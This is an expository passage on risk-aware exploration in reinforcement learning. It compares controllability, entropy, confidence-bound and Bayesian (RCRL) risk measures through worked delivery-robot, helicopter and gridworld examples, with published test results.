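Each update moves $C$ a fraction $\alpha'$ of the way toward $-|\delta_t|$. An action whose result always matches the prediction has a controllability of zero, the highest possible, and one that keeps surprising the agent has a large negative value. Gehring and Precup use the absolute error instead of its square because a few extreme errors distort a variance much more. They also make $\alpha'$ smaller than the step size for $Q$, so that the values settle before the error estimates do. The agent then picks the action with the largest

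$$Q(s,a) + \omega\, C(s,a)$$

where $\omega$ sets how much predictability counts against reward. The method works with function approximation, in which the agent computes $Q$ and $C$ from features of the state instead of keeping a table, and the cost grows only in proportion to the number of features.

For the robot's short route, in the original units, $Q$ settles at 9. A normal trip earns 10, an error of 1, and a fall earns −10, an error of −19. The mean absolute error is $0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 19 = 1.9$, so $C = -1.9$. The long route always earns 8, so its prediction error and its $C$ are 0. The robot compares $9 - 1.9\,\omega$ with 8, and takes the long route once $\omega$ exceeds about 0.53.

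### Noisy patches and a helicopter

The first test was an 18 by 18 grid with a goal and several slippery patches. An ordinary step gave a reward of −1, and a step out of a slippery cell gave a random reward between −12 and 10. Over 10,000 trials of 2,400 episodes each, Sarsa with controllability learned faster than plain Sarsa, and its returns varied less. Intermediate values of $\omega$ gave the most stable results.

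The average reward for leaving a slippery cell is −1, the same as for an ordinary step, so the slippery patches are noisy but not harmful on average. The test therefore shows that the agent learns better when it avoids noise, but not that it avoids damage.

The measure also detects risk late. $C(s,a)$ covers a single transition, and the agent receives the random reward when it leaves a slippery cell, so the step into the patch looks risky only because the values inside it keep fluctuating. In a second test, on a small maze where several states look identical to the agent, Gehring and Precup extended $C$ beyond one transition by adding a discounted share of the next step's controllability. Two routes of equal length led to the goal, and one of them passed through a state that the agent could recognise. The agent settled on that route sooner with controllability, although a very large $\omega$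 slowed it down.

The helicopter task was the same problem of hovering in random wind that García and Fernández had used. Gehring and Precup reduced the four controls to 256 possible actions, described the state with 4,608 features, and ran each version 50 times. They tuned the learning rates for plain Sarsa and kept them for the other versions, which if anything favoured plain Sarsa. Both versions with controllability still flew significantly longer. The strongest setting, $\omega = 50$, improved performance drastically early on but then settled on an over-cautious, suboptimal policy. Since the measurements are flight times, we can't tell from them how many helicopters would have been lost during learning.

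Gehring and Precup's explanation is that one bad action can crash a helicopter, while keeping it in the air takes many good ones, so bold exploration is more dangerous than in most tasks. Waiting also does little harm, because the helicopter can usually return to the same situation later and try the unfamiliar action then. This reasoning fits hovering well but would not fit a task in which opportunities may not return.

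For tasks where safety matters less, they suggest lowering $\omega$ over time so that the agent eventually follows its values alone. This is possible because the values do not include controllability. *Safe Option-Critic* (2018) instead defines controllability as the negative variance of the temporal-difference error and adds it to the expected return in the agent's objective, so it belongs with the methods that change the goal.

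### What each number responds to

For an action with two possible rewards that differ by $D$, one of which has probability $q$, the entropy depends only on $q$. The mean absolute error is $2q(1-q)D$ once the value estimates are accurate. The table applies both measures to variants of the robot's trip.

| Outcome of the trip | Mean reward | Entropy | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, but −10 on 5% of trips | 9 | 0.199 | 1.9 |
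| 10, but −1,000 on 5% of trips | −40.5 | 0.199 | 96.0 |
| 8, but 28 on 5% of trips | 9 | 0.199 | 1.9 |
| −10, but 10 on 5% of trips | −9 | 0.199 | 1.9 |
| −10 every time | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 every time, ending on any of four floor tiles | 8 | 1.386 | 0 |

Prediction error measures risk better than entropy in two cases. If a robot's possible fall down the stairs becomes a hundred times worse, the mean absolute error rises about fiftyfold, while the entropy stays the same. Entropy also counts uncertainty that doesn't affect safety, so a robot that may stop on any of four equally safe tiles has seven times the entropy of one that may fall down the stairs.

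Neither entropy nor prediction error distinguishes good surprises from bad ones. A rare fall and a rare windfall get the same scores if the probabilities and the gap between the rewards match. A trip that ends in a fall every time scores zero on both, the same as the safest possible trip. Both methods therefore rely on $Q$ to identify bad outcomes, and Law's formula also uses the expected reward.

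Law's reward term helps less than it appears to, because it divides each action's expected reward by the largest expected reward in absolute value. If the penalty for a fall is 1,000 and $\lambda = 0.5$, the short route's risk is 0.60 and the long route's is −0.10. If the penalty is 100,000 instead, the short route's risk is still 0.60, because its own expected reward is the largest in absolute value and the fraction stays at −1. The long route's risk rises to almost zero, so the gap between the routes shrinks from 0.70 to 0.60 as the accident gets worse. The robot still avoids the stairs once it has learned $Q$, which includes the full penalty, but the risk score contributes less.

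Decision theorists found related faults in the original measure. Fischer and Kleine (2007), in *Remarks on "A measure of risk and a decision-making model"*, questioned its usefulness both for describing how people choose and for advising them how they should. Brito (2019), in *A decision model based on expected utility, entropy and variance*, compares two investments that each pay 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The probabilities of these payoffs are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 for the first investment, and 0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2 for the second. Both have a mean of 3 and an entropy of 1.47, so they get the same score for a risk-neutral investor, though the second is more likely to pay 1 or 5. Brito proposes adding the variance as a third term.

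Yang and Qiu also changed the measure in *Normalized Expected Utility-Entropy Measure of Risk* (2014), dividing the entropy by its largest possible value for the given number of outcomes. One of their examples has six equally likely payoffs between 9 and 11, with an entropy of 1.79, and another has an even chance of 9 or 11, with an entropy of 0.69. After the division, both score 1. This removes the penalty for having more outcomes, but the score still doesn't reflect that most of the six payoffs are closer to the average of 10 than 9 and 11 are.

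### Before the first accident

Like the variance penalty, both scores are least reliable before the first fall. Suppose the robot has no model and has made twenty short trips without a fall, along with some long ones. Its counts give the short route an entropy of zero and an expected reward of 10. By Law's formula, the short route's risk is −0.5 and the long route's is −0.4, so the short route, which passes the stairwell, looks safer. If the robot falls on the next trip, the scores change to −0.404 and −0.442, and from then on the long route correctly scores as safer.

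Controllability goes wrong in another way, because it counts the errors the robot makes while it is still learning a route's reward. Suppose $Q$ and $C$ start at zero, with step sizes of 0.1 and 0.01. After twenty trips, the harmless long route has a $C$ of −0.62, although its true value is 0. The short route, after twenty trips without a fall, has a $C$ of −0.77. It is correctly rated as less controllable, but only because its reward is 10 instead of 8, which produced larger errors during learning. When the robot then falls, $Q$ drops by 1.9 and $C$ by only 0.18. Unless $\omega$ is around 10 or more, the ordinary value update does more to keep the robot off the stairs than the risk measure does.

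Gehring and Precup acknowledge that early errors reflect both real randomness and poorly learned values, but they consider this useful. The agent first explores what it already predicts well, so it survives longer and has more chances to learn. The helicopter results support this argument, but the argument doesn't cover actions the agent has never tried. These actions have no recorded errors, and Gehring and Precup give no starting value for $C$. If $C$ starts at zero, the usual choice, untried actions get the highest possible controllability and the agent is drawn toward them. A large negative starting value would reverse this, but the agent's caution would then come from the designer's guess about untried actions.

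They also remark that in a deterministic environment one sample of each action is enough, so exploration is not a problem. But an agent beside a cliff could fall while taking that one sample. Function approximation helps only after a near-crash, when errors in one state also lower the controllability of states with similar features. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, therefore place the method among those that use no external knowledge, which can reduce catastrophic failures but not rule them out.

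In 2015, García and Fernández proposed combining a risk metric with a teacher, which they listed as an open problem. The agent would hand over control to the teacher in states it does not know, as PI-SRL does, and also in familiar states where its risk metric passes a threshold. The second rule could catch dangers in familiar states, which a measure of distance from known states misses.

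## UCBR and VB-RSE: what each measures and how they differ

Judging by their names, Upper Confidence Bound for Risk (UCBR) and variance-based risk-sensitive exploration (VB-RSE) differ mainly in whether their measure of risk depends on the number of trials. If a robot has never fallen on its trips past a stairwell, the entropy and variance of its outcomes are both zero, whether it has made five trips or five hundred. A confidence bound on the risk of falling is wider after five trips than after five hundred.

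Searches of the web and the main paper archives found no publication that defines UCBR or VB-RSE. The explanation below is therefore based on their names and on similar published methods, and its formulas are generic rules that may differ from the originals.

### Two definitions of risk

The names UCBR and VB-RSE correspond to the two measures common in risk-sensitive criteria, the probability of failure and the variance of the return. *Safety-Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning via Online Gaussian Process Estimation* (2019) cites Geibel and Wysotzki for the first measure and Sato and colleagues for the second.

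A probability of failure is a fixed but unknown number, so an agent can estimate it and put a limit on the error. Suppose the agent has tried action $a$ a total of $n$ times, and a fraction $\hat p$ of the tries failed. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent tries, says that the chance of the true failure rate exceeding $\hat p$ by $\epsilon$ or more is at most $e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. Setting that chance equal to a small number $\delta$ and solving for $\epsilon$ gives the upper limit

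$$U(a) = \hat p(a) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n(a)}}$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, the true failure rate lies below $U$ at least 95 per cent of the time. If no try has failed, $U$ is 0.55 after five tries, 0.27 after twenty, 0.12 after a hundred and 0.06 after four hundred, so halving it takes four times as much data.

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same expression for reward in the ordinary UCB rule. In a safety rule, the agent rejects any action whose upper bound on failure exceeds a cap, then chooses the remaining action with the highest average reward.

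A variance rule needs no cap. As in the delivery robot example, the agent takes the action with the highest penalised score $\bar r(a) - \beta\,\widehat{\text{Var}}(a)$, where $\bar r(a)$ is the average of the action's rewards so far and $\widehat{\text{Var}}(a)$ is their variance.

Either rule can change how the agent chooses actions without changing its goal. The word "exploration" in VB-RSE's name suggests that it works this way, but the name isn't conclusive, because variance is often part of the goal. In *Risk–Aversion in Multi–armed Bandits*, for example, Sani, Lazaric and Munos judge their agent against the action with the best trade-off between risk and return.

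### Three actions

In this example, an agent chooses among three actions. It has tried A and B many times, but C only a few times. Each try of C has a 10 per cent chance of a disaster, which the agent hasn't seen yet. Only disasters count as failures, not the zero rewards that B sometimes gives. The table uses $\delta = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.5$.

| Action | Tries | Rewards so far | Average reward | Upper limit on failure rate | Average minus half the variance |
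|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 every time | 1 | 0.12 | 1 |
| B | 100 | 0 or 4, equally often | 2 | 0.12 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 3 every time | 3 | 0.55 | 3 |

With a cap of 0.2 on the failure rate, the agent can't take C, so it takes B, which has the higher average of the other two. With the variance score, it takes C.

An action with a 10 per cent chance of disaster has a 59 per cent chance of causing none in five tries, so an agent in this position will more often than not have seen no disasters from C.

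The variance rule then does nothing to stop the agent from trying C again. Each further try without a disaster leaves C's score at 3, and the chance of a disaster within the next seven tries is 52 per cent. Suppose the next try is a disaster that loses 100 points. C's average drops to about −14, its variance jumps to about 1,473 and its score falls to about −751. The agent will not try C again, but only after a disaster. The agent with the cap avoids that disaster but never learns whether C was worth choosing.

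The variance rule also ranks B last, although B's average reward is twice A's and B has never caused harm. Lowering $\beta$ below 0.25 would put B ahead of A, but no value of $\beta$ makes the agent avoid C, because C's rewards have zero variance and so its penalty is always zero. After 10,000 tries of B, the variance of its rewards is still 4 and its score is still 0, while the upper limit on its failure rate has fallen to 0.012.

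One advantage of variance is that the designer doesn't have to define failure beforehand. The limit on the failure rate depends on that definition. If the designer had counted a reward of 0 as a failure, B's failure rate would be 0.5 and its limit 0.62, and the agent would have taken A. If the designer forgets to count some kind of damage, the agent can cause it on every try while the limit keeps falling. A failure rate also ignores how bad each failure was, unless the designer sets up separate categories.

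A designer who knows the worst possible reward can combine the two ideas by putting a confidence bound on the variance. One standard bound adds $w\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/(n-1)}$ to the measured standard deviation, where $w$ is the distance between the worst and best possible rewards. With a worst reward of −100 and a best of 4, $w$ is 104. After a hundred tries each of A and B, the upper bound on the variance is about 655 for A and 761 for B. For C the formula gives a figure above 2,704, the largest variance possible for rewards in this range, so the bound is 2,704. The scores become −326 for A, −379 for B and −1,349 for C, and the agent takes A. This method is suitably cautious about the untested action, but it still penalises B's harmless noise, and the scores depend heavily on the designer's figure of −100.

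### What the 95 per cent covers

The cap of 0.2 sensibly ruled out C in the example, but only because five tries were too few. C's true failure rate is 0.1, which is under the cap. If the agent collected 150 tries of C with 15 disasters among them, the upper confidence limit would fall just below 0.2 and the agent would start taking C, even though one try in ten ends in disaster. A cap that rules out C permanently has to be below 0.1.

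Under Hoeffding's formula, lowering the cap to 0.05 means an action needs 600 clean tries. The agent would then have to refuse A and B as well as C, leaving it no action unless the designer had provided a fallback such as a safe baseline policy. Much of the 600-try requirement comes from the formula rather than the problem. Hoeffding's inequality is loose when failures are rare because it covers any failure rate, including rates near one half, where luck affects the results most. We can calculate an exact limit for an action with no observed failures. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean tries in a row is $(1-p)^n$, and setting this equal to $\delta$ gives an upper limit of $1 - \delta^{1/n}$.

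| Cap on failure rate | Clean tries needed with Hoeffding's formula | Clean tries needed with the exact formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 38 | 14 |
| 0.05 | 600 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 14,979 | 299 |

The exact formula gives a limit of 0.03 for A and B after a hundred clean tries and 0.45 for C after five. A cap of 0.05 therefore admits A and B and excludes C. An action needs 59 clean tries to be admitted, and one as dangerous as C would achieve this only about 0.2 per cent of the time.

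Even the easiest of these requirements, 38 tries of C, would be dangerous for the agent to meet itself. It would have a 98 per cent chance of at least one disaster, and on average it would have nearly four. The rule forbids these tries because C is over the cap. But the limit on C falls only when somebody tries C, so if the agent relies only on its own counts, the limit will stay at 0.55 indefinitely.

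The formula also holds only for a number of tries fixed in advance. An engineer who decides to test an action exactly a hundred times and then computes the limit once has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. An agent that recomputes the limit after every try, and acts as soon as the limit falls below the cap, has many chances to be wrong. Twenty independent checks at 5 per cent each would have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one error. The agent's checks share most of their data, so its error rate is lower than that but still above 5 per cent.

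The usual fix is a union bound, which uses the fact that the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate chances. *Conformal bandits* (2025) describes the version behind the standard UCB rule, which shrinks $\delta$ over the rounds and sums the error probabilities over all actions and rounds. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes the number of rounds $T$ in the formula, replacing the fixed-sample term $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln(T^2/\delta)$.

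With this repair, the agent has to split the 5 per cent among 3,000 possible limits to cover three actions with up to 1,000 tries each. This raises the limit after a hundred clean tries from 0.12 to 0.23. A and B are now over the cap of 0.2, and C would need 138 clean tries to get under it instead of 38. Sharper methods for repeated checking reduce the extra data needed, but with all of them, a guarantee that covers a whole learning run still needs more data than a guarantee about one calculation.

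*Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a guarantee for a whole run. With $\delta = 0.1$, the probability that the agent satisfies its constraints in every episode is at least 0.9. For this guarantee, the method assumes that the agent knows the transition probabilities before it starts and has to learn only the rewards and costs.

### Methods with similar names

UCBR is different from R-UCB, a similarly named method that Bouneffouf (2014) designed for mobile apps that recommend documents. The risk in R-UCB is that the user spends time on an uninteresting document at a moment when lost time matters.

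R-UCB first describes the user's situation by place, time and company, and looks up the most similar situation in its records. For each document $d$ it adds the click-through rate $r(d)$, the share of past recommendations that the user clicked on, to a bonus for having few tries:

$$b(d) = r(d) + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{v(d)}}$$

Here $v(d)$ is the number of times the app has recommended the document and $t$ the number of the current round. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the app recommends the document with the highest $b(d)$, and with probability $\varepsilon$ it picks another at random. The risk level $R(S)$ of the situation, between 0 and 1, sets how often that happens:

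$$\varepsilon = \varepsilon_{\max} - R(S)\,(\varepsilon_{\max} - \varepsilon_{\min})$$

If $\varepsilon_{\max}$ is 0.5 and $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is 0.1, the app picks at random 50% of the time in a harmless situation and 10% of the time in the riskiest. Bouneffouf keeps $\varepsilon_{\min}$ above zero so that recommendations in risky situations can still improve.

R-UCB's risk level combines three estimates. The first is a weighted average of risk levels attached to the concepts that describe the situation, such as its place or time. The second depends on how similar the situation is to a set of predefined critical ones. The third uses the variance of the reward only to set the scale for measuring how low the reward is, so R-UCB is not a mixture of UCBR and VB-RSE. Bouneffouf sets a threshold at the average click-through rate over all situations minus twice its spread. A situation at or below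 the threshold has a risk of 1, and above it the risk falls linearly to 0 as the click-through rate rises to 1. With an average of 0.3 and a spread of 0.05, the threshold is 0.2, so a situation with a click-through rate of 0.6 has a risk of 0.5. A situation in which users never click gets the maximum risk, even though its reward has no variance.

R-UCB also limits risk less than its name suggests. It assigns risk to situations, not documents, so it can't tell a risky recommendation from a safe one. It makes fewer random picks in riskier situations, but the bonus in $b(d)$ stays the same. At round 205, a document that the app has recommended five times has a bonus of 1.46, and one that it has recommended a hundred times has a bonus of 0.33. Since no click-through rate exceeds 1, the nearly new document ranks higher even if nobody has ever clicked on it. By the formula, the app would recommend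 it even in the riskiest situation, nine times out of ten with the settings above.

UCB-V, another similar name, contains a variance, but the variance makes an action more attractive. *A Comparative Analysis on the Performance of Upper Confidence Bound Algorithms* (2026) gives its index as

$$\bar r(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2\,\widehat{\text{Var}}(a)\ln t}{n(a)}} + \frac{3w\ln t}{n(a)}$$

with $w$ again for the range of rewards. The average reward of a noisy action is harder to pin down, so UCB-V gives it a wider interval and keeps trying it for longer. The last term covers errors in the variance estimate itself, which matter most in the early rounds. In the three-action example, with $t = 205$ and a range of 4, the index is 1.6 for A, 3.3 for B and 15.8 for C. The agent goes straight for C, mainly because it has tried C only five times.

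*Conformal bandits* also describes a mean-variance version of the UCB rule, which ranks actions by a score from portfolio theory that weighs expected gain against variance. This is closer to what VB-RSE's name suggests. *A General Framework for Bandit Problems Beyond Cumulative Objectives* (2018) derives upper-confidence rules for a family of such risk-adjusted scores, including mean-variance and conditional value-at-risk, the average of the worst outcomes. These rules replace the expected reward with a different goal, and their confidence bounds are optimistic. The agent favours whichever action could still turn out to have the best score, so it also tends to choose actions it has tried only a few times.

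An agent can be optimistic about danger as well as reward. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that explores by maximising an upper confidence bound on reward while minimising a lower confidence bound on cost. In the three-action example, the lower limit on the failure rate is 0 for every action and C has the highest upper limit on reward, so this agent would choose C. The paper takes this approach because risk-averse agents tend to explore too conservatively and settle for policies that earn little or never reach the goal, as the agent that never leaves B does. Whether this optimism is acceptable depends on how much harm a violation does, and violations during training in a simulator do almost none.

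Two published methods put a pessimistic limit on danger during learning, which is what UCBR's name suggests it does. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues train a critic, a learned function that estimates how safe each state is, to err on the side of caution. They prove an upper bound on the likelihood of catastrophic failure at every training iteration. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the agent's beliefs about the environment to approximate how confident the agent can be that an action's risk is below a given level.

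### Data from before the first try

An agent with a pessimistic limit needs evidence about C from a source other than its own tries. Suppose the designer runs C forty times in a simulator without a disaster and counts those runs as real tries. The agent now has 45 clean tries, and the limit falls to 0.18, which puts C under the cap. Since C has the highest average reward, the agent takes it.

If the simulator is accurate, counting the runs this way is reasonable. A simulated C with the true 10 per cent chance of disaster would complete forty runs without one only 1.5 per cent of the time. Far more often, the simulator would produce about four disasters, which would put the limit at 0.27 and keep C excluded without any harm to the real system.

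If the simulator leaves out the cause of the failure, none of the forty runs will fail. For example, a simulator that models every floor as dry will never show a robot slipping. The formula gives a limit of 0.18 after forty runs without a failure, whether or not the simulator is accurate. Ten thousand such runs would lower the limit to 0.012 while the real failure rate stayed at 0.1.

A rough calculation shows how much a small doubt about the simulator matters. Suppose the designer thinks it equally likely that C is harmless and that it has the 10 per cent chance of disaster. If the designer fully trusts the simulator, forty clean runs reduce the probability that C is dangerous from 50 per cent to 1.5 per cent. If there is a one-in-five chance that the simulator leaves out the cause of the disaster, the same forty runs reduce it only to 17.5 per cent, and no number of further runs can bring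 it below 16.7 per cent. After the first few dozen runs, the designer would learn more by checking the simulator against reality than by running it again.

An agent can use an imperfect simulator by adding an allowance for the mismatch. If an engineer can vouch that the real failure rate exceeds the simulated one by at most 0.05, the agent adds 0.05 to the limit from the simulator runs. Forty clean runs then give a limit of 0.24, which keeps C out, and 67 would let it in. If the mismatch could be as large as the cap, simulator runs can never admit the action. The engineer's bound has to come from real measurements or an understanding of the physics, and it may be as hard to get as the failure rate.

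Many real-world problems have no simulator of sufficient fidelity, as Yang points out in *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Records of past operation are the natural substitute, but they can mislead too. Garg, Silvas and Willems (2025), in *Safe and time-efficient exploration in Reinforcement Learning-based control*, discuss methods that learn a safe way to explore from historical data, and observe that safe operation then depends on which states and actions the data cover. Suppose that the records for C come from careful operators who used it only in good weather. Forty entries without a failure provide considerable evidence about C in good weather but almost none about C in the rain. The formula can't reveal this difference because it assumes that all tries share one failure rate.

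Evidence can also come from similar actions. *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints* presents SafeOpt-MC, an algorithm for tuning the settings of a robot's controller. It fits a Gaussian process, a type of statistical model, to the measurements so far. The model gives an estimate and a confidence interval for every setting, tested or not, and the interval is narrow near tested settings and wide far from them. The algorithm tries only settings that it can class as safe with high probability. Among these, it chooses ones that might perform best or whose results might extend the set it can class as safe.

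As a simplified example, suppose a safety margin must stay above zero. Tests show that it is at least 0.8 at a setting of 1.0, and an engineer knows that it changes by at most 0.5 for each unit of the setting. Every setting between 1.0 and 2.6 is then safe, even if no one has tried it. If a test at 2.0 shows a margin of at least 0.6, the safe range extends to 3.2. The agent can thus lower its limit on an untested action without taking it. But if the margin drops suddenly somewhere, as at the edge of the stairs, the assumed rate of change is wrong, and the calculation won't reveal the error. The method also works only when actions are related. The three actions in the earlier example are not, so a thousand tries of A would reveal nothing about C.

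Garg and colleagues instead use the confidence estimate, which comes from a Gaussian process, to choose the direction of exploration. Their agent tunes the cooling system of a battery electric vehicle, changing each setting in the direction expected to teach it the most. A barrier function sets the size of the change. It grows steeply as a measured value nears its limit, and the agent's step shrinks in proportion. In simulation, the agent respected the safety constraint, came within 1.25 per cent of the true optimal action, and needed 28 per cent less experiment time than random exploration and 18 per cent less than exploration driven by uncertainty alone. On a vehicle test bench, the efficiency came within 2 per cent of the true optimum.

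The method needs external knowledge but no model of the system. Garg and colleagues assume that the limits are known in advance, usually from the components' operating guidelines, that sensors can measure the quantity at risk, and that the agent starts from a setting known to be safe. Yang also holds that nobody can ensure safety during training without external knowledge. In the cooling system, a measured value approaches its limit gradually, so the agent can slow down in time. No such gradual change precedes C's disaster, so a barrier function would have nothing to measure.

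## A Bayesian bound on the risk of an action

A designer who knows roughly what an action does can also give the agent that knowledge as a starting belief, which the agent then corrects through its own trials. Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues take this approach in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, Risk-aware Cautious Reinforcement Learning (RCRL), runs two learners side by side. One uses ordinary Q-learning to pursue reward. The other keeps a belief about the environment, computes a bound on the risk of each action, and removes actions whose bound is too high before the first learner chooses. This is close to what one would expect from the name UCBR, except that RCRL uses a belief instead of a count of failures.

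### A belief made of counts

For each state and action, the agent doesn't know the probabilities of the possible next states. RCRL describes what it believes about them with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of probabilities. The distribution has one positive number $\alpha_j$ for each possible next state $j$, and these numbers behave like counts of past outcomes. With $\alpha_0$ for their sum, the expected probability of landing in state $j$ and the variance of the belief about it are

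$$\bar p_j = \frac{\alpha_j}{\alpha_0}, \qquad \text{Var}(p_j) = \frac{\alpha_j(\alpha_0-\alpha_j)}{\alpha_0^2(\alpha_0+1)}$$

When the agent takes the action and lands in state $k$, it adds 1 to $\alpha_k$. This is the exact Bayesian update. The starting counts encode prior knowledge, and the larger they are, the more observations it takes to change the belief.

Suppose the delivery robot drives past the stairwell and can end up in any of five cells, one of which is the top of the stairs. Without prior knowledge of the outcome, the robot starts every count at 1, so the expected chance of a fall is one in five. After twenty trips that all end in the intended cell, that cell's count is 21 and the others are still 1, so the expected chance of a fall is 1/25, or 4 per cent. If the robot falls on the next trip, the chance rises to 2/26, or 7.7 per cent.

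Mitta and colleagues tested this uniform prior and two others. The weak prior starts the intended cell at 12 and each of the other four at 1, while the strong prior raises the intended cell to 96. For the robot, the expected chance of a fall is 6.25 per cent under the weak prior and 1 per cent under the strong one.

### Risk over a few steps

RCRL defines the risk of an action as the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next $m$ steps. The agent can tell which states are unsafe only within a certain distance, as a robot with short-range sensors can, and $m$ must not exceed that distance. The calculation runs backwards from the horizon. An unsafe state has risk 1, and a safe state with no steps left has risk 0. For safe states with steps left,

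$$\bar\varrho^{\,n+1}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \bar p(s' \mid s,a)\,\bar\varrho^{\,n}(s'), \qquad \bar\varrho^{\,n}(s) = \min_a \bar\varrho^{\,n}(s,a)$$

Taking the minimum amounts to assuming that after this action, the agent would behave as safely as it knows how. Otherwise the definition would be circular, because the risk would depend on the agent's later actions, which depend on the risk. Mitta and colleagues compare this to a person learning to fly a remote-controlled helicopter, who rises a little, lands at once, and tries something bolder after a few repetitions.

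They set $m$ to 2 or 3 in their tests, so the agent ignores any danger further ahead. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested a similar filter with different horizons. In one of their environments, the agent picks one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. On the more rewarding road, it risks slipping into an unsafe state at each step. With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, the final policy had a 40.1 per cent chance of an unsafe episode. With a horizon of 100 steps or more, the chance was zero, and the agent earned about half as much reward.

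### From a belief to a filter

An agent that compared only expected risks would treat a well-tested action and an untested one alike. RCRL therefore also estimates the variance of the risk. It treats the risk as a function of all the transition probabilities and works out how steeply the risk changes with each of them:

$$\bar V(s,a) = \sum_{(i,b)}\sum_{j,k} \frac{\partial \varrho}{\partial p^{ij}_b}\,\frac{\partial \varrho}{\partial p^{ik}_b}\;\text{Cov}\big(p^{ij}_b,\,p^{ik}_b\big)$$

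Here $p^{ij}_b$ is the probability that action $b$ leads from state $i$ to state $j$. Uncertainty about a transition adds to the variance only if that transition affects the risk. Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a given mean and variance, then turns the two numbers into a bound. With confidence at least $C$, the risk is no higher than

$$\Phi(s,a) = \bar\varrho(s,a) + \sqrt{\frac{\bar V(s,a)\,C}{1-C}}$$

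At $C = 0.9$ this is the mean plus three standard deviations. The table gives the robot's bounds for a single step.

| Prior | Expected risk at the start | Bound at the start | Bound after 20 trips without a fall | Bound after a fall on trip 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Weak | 0.0625 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Strong | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The agent keeps only the actions with $\Phi$ at or below a limit $\Phi_{\max}$ and chooses among them by the Boltzmann rule, using its ordinary action values. If no action passes, it enters what Mitta and colleagues call safety mode and takes the action with the lowest expected risk. With a limit of 0.33, the robot's route past the stairs fails at the start under the uniform prior and passes under the other two priors.

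The required confidence $C$ falls toward zero as the agent keeps returning to a state, so that the filter doesn't block good actions forever. At $C = 0$ the bound is the expected risk. Because $C$ depends on how often the agent has visited the state, not on how often it has tried the action, an agent that has visited a state thousands of times judges an action it has never tried there by the prior mean alone. Under the uniform prior, the route past the stairs has an expected one-step risk of 0.2, so the robot could take it without any evidence about it. If the bound were based on the number of times the agent had tried the action, it would still be at its maximum.

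### Crossing a slippery bridge

The main test is a grid of 20 by 20 cells with a narrow passage between unsafe areas. The agent earns a reward of 1 only for reaching the far side, and an episode ends when it enters an unsafe cell or has taken 400 steps. It can move in four directions or stay put. Each action works as intended 96 per cent of the time and otherwise sends the agent in a random other direction. The strong prior matches these probabilities. The agent sees two steps ahead, and $m$ is 2. Mitta and colleagues ran each setting ten times and compared the results with those of Q-learning with a penalty for failure.

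| Method | Risk limit | Episodes | Crossings | Failures | Failures per 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCRL, uniform prior | 0.33 | 500 | 404.3 | 54.2 | 10.8 |
| RCRL, uniform prior | 0.01 | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 | 27.9 |
| RCRL, weak prior | 0.33 | 500 | 424.3 | 32.1 | 6.4 |
| RCRL, weak prior | 0.01 | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| RCRL, strong prior | 0.01 | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 | 2.9 |
| RCRL, strong prior | 0.0033 | 500 | 421.3 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
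| Q-learning | none | 1,500 | 414.6 | 990.5 | 66.0 |

RCRL also learned faster than Q-learning. It reached near-optimal crossings within about 150 to 300 episodes in every setting except the uniform prior with the strict limit. Q-learning made almost no crossings in its first 500 episodes and converged in only about half its runs. Caution speeds up learning here because a failure ends the episode, so an agent that avoids the unsafe cells gets further and finds the reward sooner.

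The comparison somewhat favours RCRL, because a Q-learning agent has to enter an unsafe cell to learn that it is unsafe, while an RCRL agent can detect the danger from two steps away. Even the uniform prior contains some knowledge, because it assigns counts only to neighbouring cells.

The uniform prior did badly with the strict limit. Near an unsafe cell, the estimated risk of every action is far above 1 per cent, so the agent goes into safety mode and picks an action at random. If it stays put and nothing happens, its one-step risk estimate for staying falls from 1/5 to 1/6. Staying then looks like the safest action, and the agent chooses it again on every later visit. In one run the agent spent far more time in one such cell than anywhere else, leaving only when it slipped.

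The agent also failed less often with the weak prior than with the strong one at the same limit, although the strong prior is correct. The weak prior overestimates the chance of a slip in any one wrong direction, at 6.25 per cent instead of 1, and so keeps the agent a cell further from danger. Under the strong prior, a cell next to an unsafe one has an estimated risk of about 1 per cent, which the limit allows. But the limit applies to each action, and the shortest crossing takes 22 steps, so an agent that took a 1 per cent risk at every step would fail on about one crossing in five. Lowering the limit to 0.0033 gave both fewer failures and more crossings with the strong prior, so an accurate prior with a stricter limit is probably the better remedy.

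When Mitta and colleagues added diagonal moves, the agent with the weak prior and the strict limit made only 17.6 crossings in 500 episodes. With a limit of 0.33, it made 444.7 crossings and failed 38.9 times. A small change in the task can therefore turn a good limit into one that stops the agent from learning.

They also tried a Pacman maze with about 4,000 states, a uniform prior and a ghost that usually moves toward the player. RCRL needed 311 episodes to reach a 75 per cent success rate with $m = 2$ and 275 with $m = 3$, while Q-learning did not win once in 1,500 episodes. Since each run stopped at 75 per cent, about a quarter of the episodes were bound to fail in both settings, so the test is weak evidence about safety. With one run per setting, the gap between 311 and 275 could be due to chance.

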